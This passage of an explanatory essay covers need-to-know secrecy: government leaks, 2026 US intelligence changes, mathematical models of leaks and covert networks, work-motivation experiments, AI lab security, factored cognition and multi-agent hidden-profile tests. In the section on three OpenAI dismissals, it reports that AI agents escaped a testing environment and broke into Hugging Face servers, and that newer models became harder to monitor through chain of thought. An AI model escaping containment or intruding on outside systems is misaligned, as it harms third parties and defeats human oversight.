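Manning had a similar defense for leaking a 2007 video of an American helicopter crew killing a group of people in Baghdad, including two Reuters employees. The military had refused to release the video. The leaked reports from Iraq also recorded thousands of civilian deaths that nobody outside the government had counted. But Manning could not have read all 700,000 documents before handing them over, and some named Afghans who had helped American forces. At her sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage said he knew of nobody killed because the documents named them. His testimony weakens the strongest accusation against her but does not show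 that the risk was justified.

American courts do not let people charged with leaking argue in their defense that the public benefited. Manning received a sentence of 35 years, which Obama shortened to about seven. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013. Teixeira received 15 years. His leak is harder to defend as a public benefit, because he shared the documents with a private group of friends and had not wanted them to spread.

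### Sharing and access in 2026

Agencies still make both kinds of mistake. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that ten agencies had identified possible threats before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Some of them, including the FBI, had not fully processed or shared what they knew. Many of the warnings came from public social media posts, so need-to-know was not the main reason.

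In March 2025 senior officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss an imminent attack in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist in the chat. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent the times of the strikes over an unapproved network a few hours before they began. A classified system should have kept the journalist out by checking each person's clearance, but Signal has no such check.

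Formal policy has changed less than the events might suggest. In July 2026, ODNI still listed its Directive 501 guidance on requests, disputes and exemptions. ODNI's *ICD 504*, a directive on managing data, requires agencies to describe all their data in a shared catalog, though they may separately list data that is exempt from discovery. President Trump went further for unclassified records in March 2025, when he ordered agencies to give designated federal officials full access.

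The bigger change has been to the office that coordinates the agencies. Bill Pulte, the acting director, began firing staff in June, according to an NBC News report relayed by Outside the Beltway (*Hundreds Purged From Office of Director of National Intelligence*, 2026). The cuts soon reached the part of the office that coordinated the agencies' work. The office put a senior official on leave and was believed to have returned borrowed staff to their home agencies (DiMolfetta, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). Critics told NPR that Trump was dismantling much of what the government had built after 2001 (Myre, *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, 2026).

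Jay Clayton took over as director in August. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that he wanted the office to return to its traditional work, including coordinating 18 intelligence agencies. Clayton also closed a team that an earlier director had set up to declassify old files. It is too early to say whether the cuts have caused agencies to miss anything. But Directive 501 depends on the director's staff to settle disputes, so it may have less effect if few people are left to do that.

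The government has also pursued leakers more aggressively. WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon and the Justice Department had formed a joint task force to find and prosecute them. By September, investigators had given lie-detector tests to roughly 50 members of the military's Joint Staff, according to Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). Such tests may deter leaks, but they do not reduce anyone's access to secrets. They may also discourage officials from sharing information they are supposed to share.

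On October 23, 2026, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a software developer for a CIA contractor. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented information. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) accuses him of reaching "far outside his own duties" to obtain secrets for someone who meant to publish them. Gosztola's *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (2026) reports that an FBI affidavit says he opened at least five reports in a classified CIA database and cites articles published between March and October.

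No court has tested these allegations. Poulson (2026) reported in *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release due to lack of “fact-based evidence”* that a judge granted Brinksman conditional release four days after his arrest. If the allegations are true, the CIA's database let a developer open intelligence reports he did not need for his work, more than three years after Teixeira's arrest. The records of what he opened would have helped investigators identify him, but only after the reports had become public.

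## Models and experiments on withholding information, 2005 to 2026

Researchers have built mathematical models of how secrecy depends on the number of people who know something and on who is in contact with whom. Others have run experiments in which only some workers learned what a task was for. They use these methods because they cannot rerun a real case with fewer people in on the secret. They cannot tell from the charges against one CIA contractor, for example, how much safer the agency's reports would have been if half as many people could open them.

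### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose *n* people know a secret, and each has the same chance *p* of leaking it during some period, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is about 10% with ten people, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Cutting the number of people who know from 100 to 50 only lowers the risk to 39%. Vetting that halved each person's chance of leaking would have almost the same effect, so an organization can make up for telling more people by choosing them more carefully.

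The formula assumes that people leak independently, which is often wrong. Colleagues may share a grievance, or all be content. If half of all 100-person groups are happy and never leak, while each member of the unhappy groups has a 2% chance of leaking, the average is still 1% per person. But the chance that a randomly chosen group has a leak falls to 43%, because the leaks are concentrated in the unhappy groups, each of which has an 87% chance of a leak.

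### How long a large group can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, extended this reasoning over time to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His formula is

chance of exposure within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Here *N* is the number of people who know, *p* is each person's chance of leaking in a year, and *φ* is the chance that at least one of them does. The model covers only leaks from inside the group and assumes that a single leak exposes everything.

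A realistic value for *p* is hard to find. Grimes used three secrets that had come out: PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance program that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic testing at the FBI. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one-half by the time each secret came out, and worked backward to the lowest *p* that would fit.

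| Exposed secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest leak rate, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even so, if NASA's peak staff of 411,000 had all known about a fake moon landing, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in less than four years. To keep the risk below 5%, no more than about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years, or about 125 for a century.

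The formula understates the risk for very large groups because it treats *φ*, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks. A chance cannot exceed 1, so the formula never reaches 95% in less than three years, even if a billion people know. Multiplying the yearly chances of no leak gives less than two years for the NASA example. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used nearly the same leak rate but counted in weeks, which mostly removes the problem. A plot involving 887,000 drug company employees then reached 95% in 45 weeks, compared with more than three years for 714,000 employees in the 2016 paper. For groups of a few thousand, the two methods give nearly the same result.

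Readers soon found another error, in the part of the 2016 paper about groups that shrink as members die. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes's curves for the chance of exposure rose and then fell. A secret that has come out cannot become secret again, so the curves should have leveled off. Grimes accepted the point, and his 2021 version adds up the risk correctly as the group changes. The mistake did not affect his main results, which assumed groups of constant size.

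The data are a more serious weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes had only three examples and had largely guessed how many people were involved in each. For PRISM, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though perhaps only hundreds, or even tens, knew about the program. All three secrets had also been exposed, and nobody can collect a comparable sample of secrets that are still hidden.

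The errors from counting whole institutions can cancel if Grimes did so consistently. If only one in a hundred NSA employees knew about PRISM, the true leak rate was about a hundred times higher than his estimate. If only one in a hundred NASA employees would have known about a fake landing, the number of possible leakers was a hundred times lower than his count. The errors do not cancel if one organization divided its secrets much more strictly than the other. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, noted that Grimes did not consider small groups inside large organizations.

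Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, thought that perhaps only a few hundred people would have been in a position to reveal a fake Moon landing. If 300 people had to keep that secret for 50 years, the model gives a 6% chance of exposure using the PRISM leak rate and 97% using the FBI rate. The model is therefore of little use for judging a small, well-compartmented secret without a much better estimate of the leak rate.

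Hagen also disputed the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said the telephone company was helping the NSA collect huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to draw attention to the agency's surveillance. These warnings had little effect until Snowden produced documents. The Manhattan Project's 1,500 leak investigations support Hagen's objection, since none of those leaks made the bomb public. Grimes's rate is best read as the rate of leaks that people believe and act on.

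Hagen also overstated what the Tuskegee study shows. Grimes dated the secret from 1947, when, in his view, withholding penicillin became unethical. Hagen answered that the doctors had been deceiving their patients since 1932, so the secret had lasted 40 years, and that this one precedent made it impossible to dismiss similar theories. But at Grimes's own leak rate, a group of 6,700 has about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so a single success is not surprising. The study is also a poor example of a well-kept secret because the doctors had published their results in medical journals.

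The dispute mostly strengthens the case for need-to-know. Grimes wrote that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count toward *N*, and suspected that real conspiracies last because few people know about them, not because those people are unusually discreet. Compartments mean that fewer people could reveal the whole secret, even though just as many work on it.

### An illustration with ten compartments

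This example uses invented numbers to show how that protection also makes connections easier to miss. An organization divides its secrets equally among *k* compartments, so a spy in one of them gets 1/*k* of the total. Related clues each land in a compartment at random. The second has a 1/*k* chance of landing with the first, and so does the third, so all three land together with probability 1/*k*². With ten compartments, a spy gets 10% of the secrets, two clues land together 10% of the time, and three clues do so 1% of the time.

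Now suppose each compartment has ten people, each with a 1% chance of being disloyal, and the organization may add 20 coordinators who see everything and are equally likely to be disloyal.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one person is disloyal | Average share of secrets lost | Chance that three clues reach the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, no compartments | 63% | 63% | 100% |
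| 100 people in ten compartments | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| The same, plus 20 coordinators | 70% | 26% | 100% |

Compartments greatly reduce the organization's expected loss, though they do not make a spy less likely. The 20 coordinators undo much of this gain because each can expose everything. The chance that at least one of them is disloyal is about 18%, nearly twice the average loss from all 100 ordinary workers. With five coordinators, the chance would be about 5%.

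However, fewer coordinators would have less time to look for connections, and the last column shows only whether the clues reach someone, not whether that person notices the connection. In 2009 the clues about the Detroit bomber reached analysts who did not put them together. If the 20 coordinators noticed half of all three-clue connections, the organization would make about half of them instead of 1%. Whether that is worth an 18% risk of losing everything depends on how much the secrets and the connections are worth.

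Real clues are not distributed among compartments at random either. An organization that puts everyone working on one problem into one compartment will do better than the table suggests. One that sorts information by how it was collected, as American intelligence agencies did during the Cold War, may do worse, because clues from satellites and clues from intercepted messages always start in different compartments.

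The first few divisions do most of the harm to an organization's ability to connect clues. Splitting it in two lowers the chance that three clues fall in the same compartment from 100% to 25%. Going from 10 compartments to 20 also halves a spy's share, but lowers that chance only from 1% to 0.25%. By then, almost every connection already depends on the coordinators.

### Which links a secret group should have

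In practice people know some colleagues and not others, and a captured member can identify only the people they know. The illustration simplifies this by treating compartments as sealed. In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) asked which pattern of links best balances secrecy against communication.

They gave each possible network a communication score and a secrecy score. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out the formulas. The communication score is 1 when everyone can talk directly, and falls as messages have to pass through more people. The secrecy score is the average share of members who remain hidden after the authorities identify one of them. The best network has the highest product of the two scores, a rule from bargaining theory. A network with no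 secrecy or no communication therefore scores zero.

In the simplest version, the authorities are equally likely to catch any member first, and each of that member's links has the same chance of being detected. Two structures then compete. In a complete network, everyone is in contact with everyone else. In a star, everyone is in contact only with one central person. For a group of ten, the formulas give these results:

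| | Complete network | Star |
|---|---|---|
| Communication score | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Secrecy score, 20% chance of detecting a link | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Secrecy score, 80% chance of detecting a link | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The group should let everyone talk to everyone else when the chance of detecting a link is below one-half, and use the star when it is above. At exactly one-half, the two structures work equally well, whatever the size of the group. Oppenheimer's laboratory worked in a similar way, allowing free conversation inside a guarded fence and a few named contacts outside it.

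The star does well here only because the central person is no easier to catch than anyone else. In another version of the model, people with more links are more likely to be caught, and catching someone exposes all their contacts. The center of a ten-person star then has a 36% chance of being caught first, which would expose the whole group. Lindelauf and his colleagues found that the best structures were then either rings with some extra links or wheels, in which a central person is connected to a ring of others. These resemble loosely connected cells. If the group cares about the slowest message instead of the average one, windmill-shaped networks are close to the best.

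The three researchers later applied their framework to the Indonesian group that bombed Bali in 2002 and found that it explained most of the group's structure once they allowed for some contacts being riskier than others. In that case, the best design isolates the two people in the riskiest contact from the rest of the group as much as possible.

Other groups fit the models less well. According to a study described in the 2019 review, the cells behind attacks in Madrid and at five places in Southeast Asia became more tightly connected as the attacks approached and did little to reorganize for secrecy. One explanation is that changing who talks to whom takes time away from preparing the attack, so groups do it only when they feel threatened. Al-Qaeda did become looser after 2001, when the pressure on it increased. The models may therefore be better at describing what a secret group should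 do than what it usually does.

*A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) is about hiding one person, such as a leader, from an opponent who can attack one member. The leader wants to stay hidden and keep the rest of the network connected after the attack. The best designs are a ring or a core with a fringe. In one version of the core design, half the members each have a single contact in the core, which makes the leader as hard to find as possible in a connected network.

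### Information as a source of trust

People in these networks need links to pass messages. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) describes another reason for them to share information. Criminals cannot take each other to court, so they need another way to enforce promises. In the model, each member holds incriminating information about themselves, such as an identity or an address. If Ann reveals hers to Bob, he can punish her for cheating, so everyone can rely on her more. But if the police catch Bob, they catch Ann too.

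After choosing what to reveal, the members repeatedly decide whether to contribute to the group. Each contribution helps everyone but leaves the contributor worse off overall, so members keep contributing only under threat of punishment. The authorities can either monitor particular people regardless of how active they are, for example by reading their mail, or look for the criminal activity itself, which puts more active members at greater risk.

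When the authorities monitor everyone about equally, the group should either reveal nothing or form pairs in which each person holds only the other's information. When some members are much more exposed than others, the group should form a hierarchy in which the most exposed members reveal themselves to one or two of the safest.

A simplified example from the paper shows why. Having someone's information is worth 1 to the group, and losing a member subtracts 2. Members A and B each have a one in four chance of being caught, and C and D are at greater risk. A and B should always exchange information, because the expected loss from each disclosure is only 3/8. C can reveal information either to D or to one of the safer pair. Confiding in D has the smaller expected loss as long as the risk to C and D is no more than 7/16, so the group forms two pairs. Above that, C and D are too likely to be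 caught to confide in each other, so each should confide in A or B instead.

If monitoring everyone equally would lead the group to form pairs, the authorities do better to leave one member unwatched and divide their attention among the rest. The group then organizes itself around the unwatched member, and this hierarchy works less well for the group than pairs would have. If the authorities look for criminal activity instead, the best structure for the group can be a hierarchy whose head commits no crimes. Baccara and Bar-Isaac compared this to theories about the leadership of the Sicilian Mafia.

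Both models support choosing as coordinators the people an opponent is least likely to reach. But they cover opponents who catch people, while the CIA's worst losses came from Ames, who volunteered to spy. A government agency can also enforce its rules through contracts and prosecutions, so it has less use for mutual blackmail. Neither model includes the main problem the 9/11 Commission described, that two facts may be useful only in combination, because both models give a message the same value wherever it goes.

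### Telling workers what a task is for

The models also leave out how people work when they do not know the purpose of their work. Experiments can measure this better than history can, because researchers can choose at random which workers are told the purpose and keep the task and the pay the same.

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs. The workers had to click on the center of each of 90 cells in a medical image, which took about five minutes. They earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked. They did not know they were in an experiment.

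The researchers told one group that it was marking tumor cells to help cancer researchers, and thanked its members. Another group marked "objects of interest" with no explanation. The last group also got no explanation and was told that its work would be discarded.

| Result | Told the purpose | No explanation | Told that the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
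| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average number of images, among those who labeled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Average share of cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

People who knew the purpose of the work were more likely to start it and did more once they had started. Together, these effects produced about 23% more images for each person recruited.

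Withholding the purpose made workers label fewer images but had little effect on their accuracy. When the researchers counted every image equally and allowed for the workers' country, those who knew the purpose were only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than those given no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers told that their work would be thrown away were more careless, labeling about as many images as the group given no explanation but with accuracy 7.2 points lower.

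The experiment may understate the effect of knowing the purpose, because some workers who were not told the purpose guessed it. One assumed that the objects were cells. The experiment may also overstate the effect, because the workers who were told the purpose were also thanked, and some of their extra effort may have been a response to the thanks.

Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist, and his colleagues found much larger effects in a 2007 experiment with callers who asked a university's former students for donations. Some callers briefly met a student whose scholarship the donations had paid for. A month later, these callers were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money than before. Callers who only read a letter from the student did not improve significantly. Among those who met the student, the quantity of work, measured by time on the phone, rose far more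 than its quality, measured by money raised per minute, which rose by only about 12%.

In a 2008 paper, Grant reported that callers who read stories about how donations had helped students more than doubled the number of pledges they obtained, while those who read about how the job could help their careers did not improve. In another experiment, lifeguards who read about rescues later worked more hours.

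Grant's results come from small groups, with only a few dozen callers in the 2007 experiment, and small studies that find an effect often overestimate it. Grant also did not test need-to-know directly, because he made the purpose of the work more vivid to people who had already been told it. The callers knew that they were raising money for a university, and the lifeguards knew what their job was.

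A 2019 meta-analysis of dozens of studies, by Blake Allan and colleagues, found that people who considered their work meaningful were much more satisfied with their jobs. They also tended to rate their own performance higher, but this link was only small to moderate. These correlations do not show that telling people the purpose of their work would make them do it better. People may find their jobs more meaningful because they are good at them.

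### Why Feynman's figure is so much larger

Feynman remembered that output rose ninefold after he told the punched-card operators at Los Alamos what they were calculating. Historians' counts imply that it rose by a factor of three to four and a half. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, output rose by less than a quarter.

Much of the gap probably comes from everything else that changed at Los Alamos, including the manager, the machines and the operators' experience. Running three decks of cards at once could have tripled output by itself. Combined with a 23% gain, that would raise output to about 3.7 times its earlier level, which is within the historians' range. Output could therefore have risen as much as the historians report even if the lecture motivated the operators no more than a sentence about tumor cells motivated online workers. However, the lecture may also be the reason the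 operators began running several decks.

The two groups also differed in how much freedom they had to improve their work. The online workers could only label more images or click more carefully, because the researchers had fixed the procedure. Feynman's operators had months to work and could reorganize the whole calculation. They were also soldiers in a war who learned that they were helping to build a decisive weapon, while the online workers were doing a one-time job that paid a few cents.

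The soldiers also learned how to interpret their results. Chandler and Kapelner tested motivation almost alone, since the phrase "tumor cells" did not make it any easier to find the center of a cell. Their result suggests that even a general explanation of why a job matters can lead people to work somewhat harder.

Neither they nor Grant tested whether people who know the purpose of their work are better at noticing when their instructions are wrong, which the engineers at Oak Ridge needed to do. An experiment could measure this by planting a mistake that only someone who understood the task would catch, as some tests on AI agents now do.

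## Need-to-know in AI companies and among AI agents, 2018 to 2026

AI companies have to decide what information to give each employee and each AI agent they use. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. Companies restrict what employees know mainly to keep spies and rivals from stealing their research. They divide information among agents mostly because a model can take in only so much text at once.

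### Project compartments at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024. It moved faster on this after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) describes the resulting policy of "information tenting", which restricted access to sensitive algorithms and new products.

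While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that staff first had to be "read in" to a project, a phrase American intelligence officers also use for joining a compartment. This is need-to-know in the strict sense, since it applied even to trusted employees.

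Some employees found OpenAI's rules almost impossible to work with. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reprints one person's remark that "you either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the rules. City AM wrote that they had slowed collaboration, but nobody has published a measurement of the delay. All these accounts are based on a single Financial Times report, which relied on several people close to the company.

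An all-or-nothing tent is a crude compartment because a spy inside it can learn about the whole project, while a colleague outside who has already solved one of its problems may never hear that the problem exists. Los Alamos also admitted people to nearly everything or nothing, but almost everyone who could help design the bomb was inside.

Tents would not have stopped the copying OpenAI complained about, because distillation requires only the answers a model gives its users. Tents can protect research methods and future plans. They can also help protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but OpenAI relied more on other measures for this, such as keeping its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

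Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divided its secrets more finely, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company limited how many people knew about each "compute multiplier", a technique for getting better results from the same computing power. Only a few employees could leak all of these techniques, though more could each leak one. This arrangement matches the illustration with ten compartments and has the same weakness, since the few people who know everything are the most valuable targets.

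OpenAI's tents do not seem to have covered everything. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the company's practices described a much more open system. OpenAI stored most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged spies, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

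OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. Both descriptions may be accurate, since OpenAI could have restricted its most secret files and conversations while leaving much ordinary code open. But ordinary code can reveal a secret project, just as purchase orders from Los Alamos could have revealed what the laboratory was building.

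Speed was the main argument against stricter controls. Employees had taken their worries to OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". That August, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

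### The recording device

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, on October 9. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes camera footage that showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. These are allegations, and no court has convicted him.

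If the claims are true, need-to-know was partly effective. The engineer could not attend the meetings, so he took the risk of planting a device, which his colleagues soon found. But the room was a weak point in any system of compartments because executives coordinate work across them. Their meetings there covered unpublished research, product plans, dealings with governments and commercial relationships, so a single recording could have exposed secrets from many projects.

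A court filing also accused Alfozan of using an employee AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. AsiaOne reported that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to AsiaOne's request for comment.

An internal AI assistant can defeat need-to-know if it searches all the company's documents for anyone who asks. Robert Hanssen had to think of the right search terms when he looked through the FBI's files, but an employee can ask an assistant a question in plain English and get a summary. One remedy is to apply the formal access rule to the assistant, so that it can open only the documents that the person asking could open.

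### Hiring from intelligence agencies

The companies have also hired people who used to do this work for the government. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta bars employees outside its Superintelligence Lab from the lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

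The companies say they restrict information to guard against espionage by foreign governments and competitors. Anthropic warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that governments or rivals might pressure employees. Need-to-know is only one of the defenses against these threats.

| Measure | Example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know | OpenAI's limits on who could discuss o1 | What each employee may learn |
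| Vetting | Anthropic's checks on the people it hires | Who gets a position of trust |
| Monitoring | Anthropic's "internal risk" staff | What people do with their access |
| General confidentiality | OpenAI's policies on handling sensitive information | What people may do with information they already have |

### Three dismissals and the problem of outside checks

The best-known dispute over secrecy at an AI company in 2026 was mostly about general confidentiality. In early October, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three employees. It told reporters they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

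The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident, and Korbak was its technical contact.

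OpenAI did not publish its specific reasons, but each of the three gave an account. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said she was fired for opening an executive's email.

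OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the evidence is confidential.

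Korbak was supposed to know about the Hugging Face incident. The dispute in his case is about what he could pass on, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI's project compartments work. Wang's case is closer to need-to-know. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. By their account, she later clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. Bell and LaPadula had expected that it would be difficult to withdraw access when the need for it ended.

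The letter objected mainly that fear and unclear rules would weaken both safety work and outside checks. It argued that safety staff often see risks first and rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them. If employees cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, they may avoid useful ones that the rules permit. FBI agents behaved in much the same way before September 11, when they came to believe the wall was stricter than it was.

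The Hugging Face investigation supports part of this argument. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, could describe the scale of the attack and the agents' behavior only because OpenAI let them examine internal records, though they still called their investigation brief. An outsider who sees only a company's public statements cannot tell whether its records contradict them.

Project compartments could cause a similar problem inside a company. Korbak had worked on why OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. To find the cause, a researcher may need to know how several other teams built and trained the models. Safety staff therefore need unusually wide access, which carries the same risk as the access George Koval had when he checked many different workshops for radiation. But the letter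 contains no claim that a tent had kept its authors from anything they needed, so this cost is possible rather than documented.

A company can reduce the conflict by admitting a few outsiders under contract instead of publishing its secrets. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. In November, however, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. How useful the reports are will depend on how OpenAI uses those powers and whether the agreed scope includes its most secret projects.

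### Factored cognition

Some AI researchers have proposed giving workers very little context for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Their proposal, called factored cognition, is to split a hard problem into many small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole. It is closely related to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's ideas for supervising AI systems on problems too difficult for any one person to check. If each step is small, a person can judge whether an AI system did it well.

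Suppose someone wants to know whether a thousand-page file shows that a drug is safe. The first worker has not read the file, and asks others how many trials it contains, what side effects they found and whether the patients were typical. Each of these workers can split their question again, until someone needs to read only one page to answer. The workers then pass their answers back up, and each combines the answers they asked for, without anyone reading the whole file.

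Ought, a nonprofit research organization, began testing the idea around 2018, using people as stand-ins for future AI systems. In its relay experiments, programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each worked for about ten minutes, starting from the code and notes that earlier programmers had left. Some relays reached a correct answer. But every programmer could read the whole puzzle, so the experiment restricted each person's time more than their information. A correct answer also does not show that a relay is as good as one programmer working for the same total time.

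Ought tested limited information more directly in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). It prepared short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews and divided each argument into steps. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Ought reasoned that an argument for a false claim must contain a bad step, which someone should notice even if nobody sees the whole argument.

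This worked for some arguments, where participants identified implausible steps and rejected false claims. But they often disagreed about whether a particular step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. One difficulty is that a quotation can support a claim when read alone, while the next sentence of the review contradicts it.

Disagreement about single steps matters because errors accumulate. If a solution needs *n* steps, and each worker independently gets a step right with probability *q*, then

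chance that every step is right = *q*ⁿ

If each worker is right 95% of the time, all the steps succeed in about 60% of ten-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks. Checking can improve these odds, as it did for the hand-computing group at Los Alamos, which did its more important calculations twice. But two workers who lack the same fact may make the same mistake, and then repeating the step does not help.

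OpenAI later applied a similar method to a practical task, summarizing novels, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A model summarized short sections of a book, then summarized the summaries until one remained. A model summarizing one section cannot know which minor detail will later explain the ending. People who had read the book rated about 5% of the results as highly as an average human summary. Many of the others read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

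The central dispute is whether most hard problems can be split this way. Supporters can argue that a bad result shows only that someone divided the task badly, and that later workers could go back and ask about a missing detail. Critics can reply that those workers would first have to know the detail was missing.

### Agents that each hold part of the facts

Tests on groups of language models show how serious this problem can be. They use the hidden profile, a method psychologists introduced in 1985. Each member of a group receives shared facts that favor a wrong choice, along with private facts that reveal the right one when the group combines them. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of such experiments on people, which found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone had than on facts only one member knew.

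Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a test called HiddenBench from 65 of these tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. The facts they share make a town across a bridge and another beyond a tunnel look better than a school on a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these four facts rule out both towns and leave the school as the only choice, but no single fact is enough to show this.

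Across 15 models, groups of agents with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The researchers also tested groups of people on three of the tasks.

| Group | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
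| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

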